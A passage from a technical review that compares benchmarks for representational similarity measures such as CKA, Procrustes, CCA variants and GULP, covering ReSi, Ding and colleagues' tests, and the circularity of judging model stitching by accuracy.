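Ding and colleagues applied the procedure to several sets of networks. The table gives Spearman's $\rho$, averaged over layers where they tested layers separately.

| What varied | Behaviour | CKA | Procrustes | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed and depth, BERT base | Probe: does a sentence answer a question? | 0.876 | 0.862 | 0.763 |
| Seed and depth, BERT base | Probe: film reviews | 0.905 | 0.890 | 0.829 |
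| Seed and deleted components, BERT base | Probe: film reviews | 0.751 | 0.860 | 0.870 |
| Fine-tuning seed, BERT base | Accuracy on HANS | 0.462 | 0.551 | 0.568 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds, BERT medium | Accuracy on antonyms | 0.227 | 0.243 | 0.204 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds, BERT medium | Accuracy on numbers | 0.122 | 0.071 | 0.031 |
| Seed and depth, ResNet-14 | Probe: CIFAR-100 | 0.507 | 0.485 | – |
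| Seed and depth, ResNet-14 | Probe: SVHN | 0.372 | 0.363 | – |
| Seed, ResNet-14 | Accuracy on corrupted images | 0.057 | 0.060 | – |

PWCCA has no results for images because those layers had more dimensions than there were inputs.

**Depth.** The first set contained all 12 layers of ten BERT models. Probe accuracy depends strongly on depth and only weakly on the seed, so a measure does well here if it is more sensitive to depth than to the seed. CKA had the highest correlations and PWCCA the lowest, as in the specificity test. For the ResNets, all the correlations were much lower, and the difference between CKA and Procrustes was too small to matter. CKA was slightly ahead on both probes by Spearman's $\rho$, and Procrustes was slightly ahead by Kendall's $\tau$.

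The test on deleted components used ten seeds for each of the last five layers, with 14 levels of deletion ranging from none of the 768 components to all but one. CKA came last, as in the preliminary test. In the final layer, its correlation was 0.766, compared with 0.932 for Procrustes and 0.955 for PWCCA. The levels were unevenly spaced, and half of them removed at least 650 components. A set with a larger share of mild deletions might have given different correlations, because CKA barely changes under them.

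**HANS.** The next benchmark tested whether a score can detect differences between models that ordinary data doesn't reveal. It used 100 copies of BERT base that McCoy and colleagues had fine-tuned from the same pretrained network with different seeds. Like the copies that Brown and colleagues stitched, these judged whether one sentence follows from another, and differed mainly on sentences designed to catch models that rely on shared words. HANS is a collection of such sentences. For example, "the doctor thanked the lawyer" doesn't imply "the lawyer thanked the doctor", although both contain the same words. On pairs like this, the copies' accuracy ranged from 0 to nearly 60%.

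All three measures correlated with the differences in HANS accuracy, although Ding and colleagues computed the distances from ordinary sentences only. The internal differences that affect unusual inputs were therefore partly detectable in the activations for ordinary ones. This is useful because nobody has examples of every situation in which a network might fail.

The correlations vary widely between layers, which the averages in the table don't show. In layers 6 and 7, CKA was marginally the best of the three, with correlations of 0.641 and 0.658. In layer 12 it fell to 0.192, while PWCCA still had 0.574. Ding and colleagues checked the differences between scores by resampling the 100 models 2,000 times. In layers 8 to 12, PWCCA was significantly better than Procrustes, and Procrustes was significantly better than CKA. In earlier layers, the differences were only sometimes significant.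 These results give researchers good reason to avoid CKA when comparing final layers, but not when comparing middle layers.

Ding and colleagues also tested plain mean CCA but left it out of the main comparison because they considered PWCCA far better, though their layer-by-layer results are less clear. Mean CCA averaged about 0.75 for deleted components, the same as CKA, but about 0.58 on HANS, slightly higher than PWCCA. The weighting that PWCCA adds to mean CCA therefore helped a lot for deleted components but not at all on HANS.

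The remaining sets, called the challenge sets, came from networks trained from scratch with different seeds. The language networks were 100 copies of the smaller BERT medium, one for each combination of ten pretraining seeds and ten fine-tuning seeds. One test required them to recognise that antonyms can make two sentences contradict each other, and another required reasoning about numbers. For images, 100 ResNet-14s classified CIFAR-10 pictures with 19 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur and fog.

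No measure did well on any of these tests. The highest correlation was 0.243, for Procrustes on antonyms, so distance rank accounted for only about 6% of the variation in accuracy rank. On numbers, most layers showed no significant correlation. For images with altered contrast, the correlation was negative for both Procrustes (−0.225) and CKA (−0.145), so networks further from the reference by these measures tended to be closer to it in accuracy.

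Ding and colleagues suggest two reasons. Accuracy varied less between these networks than it did on HANS, which leaves a weaker signal to detect, and differences in both pretraining and fine-tuning may be harder for a measure to handle. They published the sets as a challenge for future measures.

The Procrustes distance did best overall. It came first in only one of the six language rows but second in the other five, whereas CKA and PWCCA each came last at least twice. Its average over those rows was 0.580, compared with 0.557 for CKA and 0.544 for PWCCA. This lead is small and depends on which benchmarks are included in the average. Two more tests of deleted components would have helped PWCCA, and two more tests of depth would have helped CKA.

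### What the correlations depend on

The results depend on the choice of behaviour and networks. For example, a change of seed can be noise for one behaviour but matter for another. The specificity test counted every reaction to the seed as an error. On HANS, the networks differed only in their fine-tuning seed, so measures scored well when their reactions to the seed tracked differences in behaviour. PWCCA failed the specificity test but had the highest correlation on HANS. Ding and colleagues concluded that some sensitivity to seeds reflects real differences in behaviour, so their original assumption that all of it was error was too simple.

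They also expected correlations well below 1 in any single benchmark, because a distance should reflect all the important differences between two representations, while each benchmark measures only one kind of behaviour. If two networks differ in ways that affect grammar but not film reviews, a measure that detects the difference will correlate less well with results on a film-review probe. The best evidence for a measure is therefore a consistently high correlation across many behaviours, and this study tested only a few.

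Probe accuracy is itself a debatable standard. A linear probe may pick up information that the network's later layers don't use, and it may miss information that they do use. In the deletion benchmark, Ding and colleagues had to leave out the earlier BERT layers because probes on them barely beat chance, although those layers clearly pass on everything the later ones need.

Accuracy on HANS or on corrupted images avoids these problems because it measures what the whole network does. But it doesn't describe any single layer. If two networks start to differ only in layer 9, a measure that scores their third layers as similar is correct, but the benchmark will still penalize the measure for that score.

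The benchmark also has the problem, mentioned earlier, that equally accurate networks can make different mistakes. Klabunde and colleagues give the limits. If the error rates are $e_1$ and $e_2$, the share of inputs on which the two networks disagree lies between

$$|e_1-e_2| \quad\text{and}\quad \min(e_1+e_2,\,1).$$

Two networks that are each wrong on 20% of inputs may agree on every input or disagree on up to 40% of them. The accuracy gap is zero in both cases, so the benchmark penalises a measure that correctly scores the disagreeing pair as very different. Using an accurate reference network reduces the problem, since two networks with 5% error can disagree on at most 10% of inputs. This helps much less on HANS, where even the best network got more than 40% of the examples wrong.

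Comparing the two networks' answers directly would be better. Klabunde and colleagues describe a version of disagreement that corrects for accuracy by measuring how far the observed value lies between the lowest and highest values possible given the networks' error rates. If two networks have error rates of 20% and 25% and disagree on 10% of inputs, the limits are 5% and 45%. The corrected disagreement is then $(10-5)/(45-5)$, or 0.125, which means the networks make largely the same mistakes.

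The networks are also old and small by current standards, and the ranking of the measures hasn't been the same in every test. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* reran the depth and deletion tests on image networks, as described in the previous section, and questioned the recommendation of Procrustes. In the depth test on SVHN, the correlation for Procrustes was 0.99 with ResNets but not significantly different from zero with vision transformers.

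*From Layers to Networks* (Khandait and Gerken, 2026) used the challenge sets for language to test a version of CKA that combines several layers. This version turns each layer's table of similarities into a random walk, in which a step from one input to another is more likely if the layer represents them similarly. Multiplying the walks of several layers gives one table for the whole network, and CKA then compares the tables of two networks. The correlation was 0.41 on antonyms and 0.20 on numbers, compared with 0.23 and 0.12 for ordinary CKA.

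Part of that improvement may come from how the benchmark averages its results. The figures for ordinary CKA are means over eight layers, some much more informative than others. On numbers, CKA reached 0.26 in layer 6 and 0.25 in layer 7, both higher than the combined measure's score. On antonyms, no single layer exceeded 0.35 with any of the three main measures, so the gain there is more convincing. Choosing the best layer after seeing the results favours ordinary CKA, but the new measure's advantage on numbers is still uncertain.

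Ding and colleagues tested five measures (CKA, Procrustes and three versions of CCA) but not stitching, which is the main gap for the dispute between stitching and similarity scores. A high correlation for CKA in their benchmarks shows that CKA tracks probe accuracy or performance on unusual inputs, not that layers with high CKA can replace each other.

The same procedure could include stitching in two ways. One could treat the accuracy lost by stitching as another distance and check whether it follows the behaviour gaps, as the rerun on image networks did for direct matching. Or one could replace the behaviour gap between A and B with the accuracy lost by stitching them, and rank the similarity scores by how well they predict that loss. The correlation of 0.28 that Sanyal and colleagues found between CKA and the accuracy lost by stitching comes close to this second test. Later benchmarks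 have added many more measures and networks, but most still judge the measures against probes or outputs.

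## Do larger benchmarks agree on the best measure?

Larger benchmarks don't agree on the best measure. They have compared up to 24 similarity measures on networks for images, text and graphs, and the ranking depends on the networks and the definition of behaviour. CKA and the Procrustes distance usually do better than the CCA variants. None of these benchmarks appears to rank task-trained stitching alongside the scores, so they can't show whether stitching matches behaviour more closely than CKA or CCA does.

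### ReSi: two kinds of standard

The broadest comparison, *ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024), ran 24 measures on 14 network designs and seven datasets. The seven image classifiers are three ResNets, two VGGs (an older convolutional design) and two vision transformers. The three language models are BERT, its relative ALBERT, and SmolLM2, which has 1.7 billion parameters. The other four are graph neural networks, which label items connected by links, such as papers that cite each other. Five of the six tests use only the last hidden layer, whose activations go straight into the final classifier.

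Two tests judge the measures by the networks' outputs. For each design and dataset, ten networks differ only in their seed, which gives 45 pairs. One test correlates the similarity scores with the gap in accuracy, much as Ding and colleagues did, but over all pairs instead of comparing every network with a single reference. The other compares the two networks' answers input by input. It uses the share of inputs on which their top answers differ, and also the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) between their lists of class probabilities $p$ and $q$:

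$$\mathrm{JSD}(p,q)=\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\Vert\,m)+\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\Vert\,m),\qquad m=\tfrac12(p+q).$$

If one network gives two classes probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and another gives them 0.6 and 0.4, both choose the same class, so they don't disagree. Their JSD is still about 0.06 because they differ in confidence.

The table averages the published rank correlations over all designs and datasets of each type. Higher values mean the measure follows behaviour more closely. The linear regression score is the $R^2$ of direct matching. Jaccard similarity finds each input's ten nearest neighbours in each layer, then divides the number of neighbours that appear in both sets by the number of distinct neighbours across the two sets. If five of the ten are the same, the result is 5/15, or 0.33.

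| Networks | Behaviour | CKA | Procrustes | SVCCA | Linear regression | Jaccard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images (14 settings) | Accuracy gap | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.04 | – | 0.05 |
| Images | JSD | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.10 | – | 0.38 |
| Text (6 settings) | Accuracy gap | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Text | JSD | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.22 |
| Graphs (10 settings) | Accuracy gap | 0.00 | 0.02 | −0.11 | −0.06 | −0.04 |
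| Graphs | JSD | 0.19 | 0.26 | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.28 |

Linear regression has no average for images because the calculation failed for some networks. PWCCA failed too often to include.

All of these correlations are low, and those with the accuracy gap are close to zero for images and graphs. Networks trained by the same recipe usually have similar accuracy, so the order of the small gaps may be mostly chance. JSD compares the networks on every input, so there are more differences for the measures to detect.

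The correlations behind these averages also vary widely. On CIFAR-100, the correlation between CKA and the accuracy gap was 0.90 for the larger vision transformer and −0.17 for the smaller one. Procrustes, Jaccard and SVCCA showed the same contrast. One or two badly trained networks among the ten would be enough to produce it, because they would be far from the others in both accuracy and activations. The 45 pairs are not independent, since each shares a network with 16 others.

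### ReSi: networks trained differently

The other four tests don't use outputs as the standard. Three of them involve groups of networks trained in different ways, and a good measure should rate networks as more similar within a group than between groups. In the first, the groups differ in how many of their training labels were random. In the second, they differ in how reliably a shortcut predicted the label during training. For images, the shortcut was a small dot whose colour indicated the class. In the third, they differ in how heavily the training data was altered, for example by adding noise to photographs.

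For these tests, the benchmark ranks all pairs of networks from most to least similar and measures how well the ranking puts pairs from the same group first, using the area under the precision-recall curve. A perfect ranking scores 1. With three groups of five networks, 30 of the 105 pairs are from the same group, so a random ranking scores about 0.29.

The last test compares layers within one network, where similarity should fall as the layers get further apart. Its score is a rank correlation. The table gives results for BERT on film reviews and for ResNet-18 on a 100-class subset of ImageNet.

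| Test | Network | CKA | Procrustes | PWCCA | SVCCA | Linear regression | Jaccard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random labels | BERT | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.27 | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Random labels | ResNet-18 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Shortcuts | BERT | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.46 | 0.64 |
| Shortcuts | ResNet-18 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.55 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Altered data | BERT | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.35 | 0.61 | 0.40 | 0.39 |
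| Altered data | ResNet-18 | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.94 | 0.79 |
| Order of layers | BERT | 0.96 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| Order of layers | ResNet-18 | 0.87 | 0.55 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

The BERT test on altered data had only two groups, so a random ordering would score about 0.44. PWCCA, linear regression and Jaccard scored worse than that.

The shortcut test is the most relevant to stitching because it checks whether a measure can distinguish networks that rely on different cues. For the ResNet, CKA, Procrustes and Jaccard all separated the groups perfectly. For BERT, CKA was only slightly better than chance, and Jaccard was clearly the best of the six.

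The random-label test is harder to interpret. Two networks that memorised random labels may have done so in quite different ways, and a measure that correctly detects this scores lower. Very crude measures can also do well. With ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, CKA scored 0.45 and Procrustes 0.42, while comparing only the length of each layer's average activation vector scored 1.00. That comparison found a symptom of random labels without comparing how the layers represent individual images, so it doesn't need the two networks to process the same inputs.

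Klabunde and colleagues checked that the groups behaved differently and dropped those whose accuracies overlapped. This makes the expected grouping more credible, but it also makes the standard partly dependent on the networks' outputs.

Across all six tests, CKA ranked first for text, eighth for images and eleventh for graphs. Jaccard was best for images, and measures based on nearest neighbours did well on graphs. Procrustes was consistently in the top half. The CCA variants were generally weaker than measures that align two layers or compare tables of similarities. For JSD and disagreement alone, the benchmark's recommendations are Jaccard for images, distance correlation (a relative of CKA based on distances) for text, and RSA for graphs.

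Small preprocessing choices also had large effects. ReSi includes two versions of the Procrustes distance that differ only in whether they first scale each layer to the same overall size. For one graph network, scaling raised the correlation with JSD from −0.18 to 0.63. For BERT trained on random labels, it lowered the score from 0.86 to 0.49. Information about the overall size of the activations therefore helped the comparison for BERT but hurt it for the graph network.

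For language models, the results also depended on which tokens were used. The shortcut test on sentence pairs used either BERT's special classification token or an average over all tokens. Averaging raised PWCCA's score from 0.56 to 0.83, the highest of any measure, and lowered linear regression's from 0.46 to 0.23. CKA's score barely changed, falling from 0.59 to 0.53.

### GULP: a distance built from predictions

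Other researchers have started from a standard of behaviour and derived a measure from it. Boix-Adserà, Lawrence and colleagues (2022), in *GULP*, count two layers as similar if they are equally useful for linear prediction. They assign a target number $\eta(x)$ to every input $x$ and fit a ridge regression from each layer. A ridge regression is a linear readout with a penalty, of strength $\lambda$, on the squared size of its weights. They define the distance as the largest difference between the two layers' predictions over all targets of limited size:

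$$d_\lambda=\sup_{\lVert\eta\rVert\le 1}\Big(\mathbb E\big[(\beta_\lambda^{\top}\phi(x)-\gamma_\lambda^{\top}\psi(x))^2\big]\Big)^{1/2}.$$

Here $\phi(x)$ and $\psi(x)$ are the two layers' activations, and $\beta_\lambda$ and $\gamma_\lambda$ are the fitted weights. To compute the distance, they use the covariance matrices $\Sigma_\phi$ and $\Sigma_\psi$ and the covariance between the layers, $\Sigma_{\phi\psi}$. With $P=(\Sigma_\phi+\lambda I)^{-1}$ and $Q=(\Sigma_\psi+\lambda I)^{-1}$, the formula is

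$$\mathrm{tr}\big(P\Sigma_\phi P\Sigma_\phi\big)+\mathrm{tr}\big(Q\Sigma_\psi Q\Sigma_\psi\big)-2\,\mathrm{tr}\big(P\Sigma_{\phi\psi}Q\Sigma_{\phi\psi}^{\top}\big).$$

The paper says this equals $d_\lambda^2$, but it is only an upper bound. Suppose each layer has a single feature of variance 1, the two features are uncorrelated, and $\lambda=0$. The squared difference between the predictions can't exceed 1, but the formula gives 1 + 1 − 0 = 2. With 100 unrelated features in each layer, it gives 200, while the largest possible squared difference is still 1.

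The formula sums the squared differences over a complete set of independent targets, so it reflects the average target, not the worst one. This makes GULP similar to CKA and CCA, which Harvey and colleagues also derived by averaging over targets. At $\lambda=0$, GULP is a rescaled CCA distance, and with a large $\lambda$ it behaves more like CKA. The Procrustes distance is stricter. Harvey and colleagues show that a small Procrustes distance implies a small average difference between readouts, but the reverse need not hold.

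Boix-Adserà and colleagues tested GULP on 37 networks trained on ImageNet. They assigned random target numbers to 5,000 images, fitted a ridge regression to predict them from each network's activations, and measured how much the predictions differed for each of the 666 pairs. For every penalty they tried, GULP with the same penalty correlated most strongly with these differences, ahead of CKA, CCA and PWCCA.

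This was a favourable test for GULP, because its formula is based on random targets and ridge regression. The result shows that the distance remains informative for a single target, but not that it reflects a network's behaviour more generally. In a preliminary experiment with logistic regression, the usual linear method for classification, GULP did not predict how the readouts would generalise.

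In other experiments, GULP's results depended on the size of its penalty. In fully connected networks trained on digits, GULP with almost no penalty mainly separated layers by how many independent directions they used. With a moderate penalty, it grouped the networks by depth, as Procrustes did. In 16 ResNet-18s trained from different seeds, the GULP distance with a larger penalty fell smoothly during training, while the other distances changed little or briefly rose.

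ReSi set GULP's penalty to zero, so its results for GULP are results for a form of CCA. Its poor GULP scores, such as 0.30 for BERT on the shortcut test, are not evidence against the versions with a penalty.

### Information available and information used

Hayne, Jung and Carter (2024), in *Does Representation Similarity Capture Function Similarity?*, ablated (silenced) groups of neurons to distinguish the information that a linear decoder can find in a layer from the information that the network uses. They measured how each ablation changed the network's performance and what a linear decoder could read from the layer. Then they tested how well similarity measures reflected both effects.

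Every measure was more sensitive to changes in decodable information than to changes in the network's performance. Procrustes and CKA did better on average than versions of CCA with a penalty on the weights, but their lead was smaller when the measures were judged against the network's performance. A benchmark based on linear probes can therefore overstate both how well a score captures what the late layers use and how much better CKA is than CCA.

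Ablation is also a closer standard for stitching than a probe is, because it changes the layer while the late layers stay frozen.

### Agreement on individual images

Bo, Soni and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence*, compared measures using much more detailed data on networks' behaviour. They used 19 image networks, including convolutional networks and transformers, some trained with labels and some without. For each network, they trained a linear readout, mostly on the layer before the output, and recorded its answers on held-out images from 20 datasets. Some datasets changed the appearance of ImageNet images, for example by reducing them to silhouettes. Others were for new tasks, such as recognising flowers.

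They compared these answers in ten ways. Some compared the full lists of class probabilities, and others compared how often each network mistook one class for another. A third group checked whether two networks were right and wrong on the same images. One measure in this group is Cohen's $\kappa$, which corrects for the agreement that accuracy alone would produce:

$$\kappa=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}},\qquad c_{\text{exp}}=p_1p_2+(1-p_1)(1-p_2).$$

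The networks' accuracies are $p_1$ and $p_2$, and $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of images on which both are right or both are wrong. If each network is right 80% of the time and they make errors independently, this share will be 0.68. If the observed share is 0.90, $\kappa$ is $(0.90 - 0.68)/(1 - 0.68)$, or about 0.69.

Linear CKA and the Procrustes distance matched behaviour most closely among the eight similarity measures, which also included mean CCA, RSA and nearest-neighbour overlap. Linear predictivity, a measure common in neuroscience, did only moderately well. It fits a ridge regression between the two networks' activations in each direction and averages the two accuracies. Of the eight, it is the most similar to direct matching, but the average doesn't show any difference between directions, and the predicted activations are never passed through late layers.

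The set of networks may have helped CKA and Procrustes because it included some with random, untrained weights, which both measures were good at telling from trained ones. Linear predictivity did not clearly separate the two groups on one of the datasets. Untrained networks also behave very differently from trained ones, so a measure can match behaviour well overall just by making this one distinction. ReSi's tests on outputs are harder in this respect because all ten networks in a setting have the same design and training method.

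Bo and colleagues also found that the behavioural measures agreed with one another more than the similarity measures did. If that holds generally, choosing between two reasonable ways of comparing outputs matters less than choosing between CKA and CCA.

### Why the rankings conflict

The table summarises the benchmarks. It also includes Sanyal and colleagues, who used accuracy after stitching as the standard.

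| Study | Standard | CKA | CCA variants | Procrustes | Stitching or linear prediction scored? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues | Probes; accuracy on unusual inputs | Best across depths, worst for deleted components | PWCCA nearly the reverse | Best on average for text | No |
| Boix-Adserà and colleagues | Differences between ridge predictions | Behind GULP | Behind GULP | Not in this test | GULP itself is based on linear prediction |
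| Hayne and colleagues | Effects of ablation | Ahead of CCA on average | Behind | Ahead of CCA on average | No stitching |
| Klabunde and colleagues | Outputs; differences in training; depth | 1st for text, 8th for images, 11th for graphs | Generally weaker | Always in the top half | Linear regression |
| Bo and colleagues | Answers and errors on 20 image datasets | In the top two | Behind | In the top two | Linear predictivity, moderate |
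| Sanyal and colleagues | Accuracy after stitching | Weak | Not reported | Not reported | Stitching is the standard |

Some apparent conflicts come from the choice of networks. Ding and colleagues found that CKA was much worse than PWCCA at predicting differences between fine-tuned copies of BERT from their last layer. ReSi made the same kind of comparison and found that CKA was usually better. Ding and colleagues' copies all started from the same pretrained network, whereas ReSi's started from networks pretrained with different seeds. PWCCA is sensitive to small directions, which may help it compare nearly identical networks but may make it less useful when different pretraining has changed many of those directions. Ding and colleagues also judged the measures by accuracy on misleading sentences, while ReSi used ordinary ones.

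Differences in how activations are prepared can look like differences between measures. In ReSi's test on the order of layers, convolutional activations were too large for some measures, which need more inputs than dimensions or become too slow. For those measures, the benchmark treated each position in the grid as a separate input and kept only one in 49. PWCCA is presumably one of these measures, so its score of 0.11 for ResNet-18 may reflect this preparation as much as the measure itself.

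A measure's rank in ReSi can mislead because the benchmark counts the Procrustes distance and an angular version of it separately. After scaling, the distance is $\sqrt{2-2s}$ and the angle is $\arccos s$, where $s$ is the same overlap in both. The two therefore always put pairs of representations in the same order, and their results in ReSi are the same apart from rounding. A measure that ranks behind both loses two places instead of one.

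*Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2025) tested whether measures could recover known groups of vision models and divisions of the human visual cortex. A score that combined several measures consistently did better than any of them alone. But the combined score can't show which property makes two layers similar, so explaining a result still requires the individual measures.

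### The missing comparison with stitching

Balogh and Jelasity came closest to a direct comparison when they reran Ding and colleagues' tests. They scored direct matching by the stitched network's accuracy but left out task loss matching. Sanyal and colleagues and Almudévar and Ortega use stitching accuracy to judge other measures, so their results don't test whether networks that stitch well also behave similarly. In Sanyal and colleagues' experiments, the rank correlation between CKA and accuracy after stitching is 0.21, even lower than the 0.28 given earlier, while their own label-based score reaches 0.81.

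Work from 2026 doesn't seem to have filled the gap. Khandait and Gerken tested their combined-layer measures on ReSi and on Ding and colleagues' networks, using the original trained models and code. They found that performance depended heavily on the task. They compared their measures with ReSi's existing 24, which don't include stitching.

Adding stitching to ReSi's two tests on outputs would be feasible, since the trained networks are public. With 45 pairs, two directions and 30 settings, it would require training 2,700 stitching layers for each choice of cut, but finding a fair standard would be harder.

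### Judging stitching by accuracy is circular

Suppose that ReSi's accuracy test included task-trained stitching at the last hidden layer. All that remains of the receiver is its final classifier, which multiplies the activations by a matrix $W_B$. With an affine stitching layer $Sz+s$, the stitched network computes

$$W_B(Sz_A+s)+b_B=(W_BS)\,z_A+\text{constant}.$$

If $W_B$ has full rank, the stitching layer can make this equal to the sender's classifier, and the stitched network then gives the same answers as the sender. If the sender is 76% accurate and the receiver 78%, the stitching penalty is 2 percentage points, which is also the accuracy gap that the penalty is supposed to predict. Training could find a slightly different solution, but stitching would still get an excellent score, even though it would measure nothing about the two representations beyond the networks' accuracy.

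At earlier cuts, the receiver's late layers are not linear, so the stitching penalty and the accuracy gap need not match. But stitching still trains its layer on the labels and measures the result by accuracy, which is also the benchmark's standard. For example, Smith and colleagues stitched clustered noise into a digit classifier. A readout of that noise would identify every class, so both its accuracy gap from a good classifier and its stitching penalty would be close to zero. A benchmark based on accuracy would count this match as a success for stitching.

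Similarity scores can have a milder version of the same advantage. CKA, CCA and GULP can all be derived from linear readouts, so a benchmark that uses linear probes favours the properties these scores measure.

Comparing answers on individual inputs helps if the standard also corrects for accuracy. In the noise example, one sender is always right and the receiver is right 99% of the time. They agree on 99% of inputs, but the expected agreement is also 99%, so $\kappa$ is zero. Shared errors are more informative than shared successes because training labels push every network towards the same correct answers but don't specify which mistakes it should make. However, $\kappa$ counts two different wrong answers as agreement, so a benchmark should also check whether the networks make the same mistake.

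This correction isn't enough if the stitching result is itself a measure of agreement. At the last hidden layer, a stitched network that copies the sender's answers will disagree with the receiver exactly as often as the sender does, so the standard and the measure would again be the same number. A fair test would compare the stitching penalty on one set of inputs with the intact networks' shared errors on another, and would include stitching at layers well before the output.

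Shifted data offer a stronger separation. One could train and test the stitching layer on ordinary photographs, then check whether the penalty predicts how differently the intact networks behave on silhouettes or unfamiliar textures. Bo and colleagues' datasets would suit this test, as would the misleading sentences that Ding and colleagues used. The stitching layer must not train on the shifted data, or it could learn to correct the differences the test is meant to detect.

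Networks can also be grouped by how they were trained. In ReSi's shortcut test, the networks rely on the coloured dots to different degrees, and we know this without checking their answers during the comparison. Stitching may do badly on this test because, as discussed earlier, networks that use different cues can stitch well, and a stitching layer can itself learn a shortcut if its training images contain one.

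Ablation needs similar care. If the damaged network is the sender, the intact one is the receiver, and the stitching layer leaves its input unchanged, then the stitched network is the same as the damaged network. Its penalty therefore equals the performance loss used as the standard. A trained stitching layer could repair some of the damage by drawing on other neurons that carry the same information as the ablated ones. Its penalty would then depend on what the receiver could recover from the damaged layer, while the standard measures the loss without any repair.
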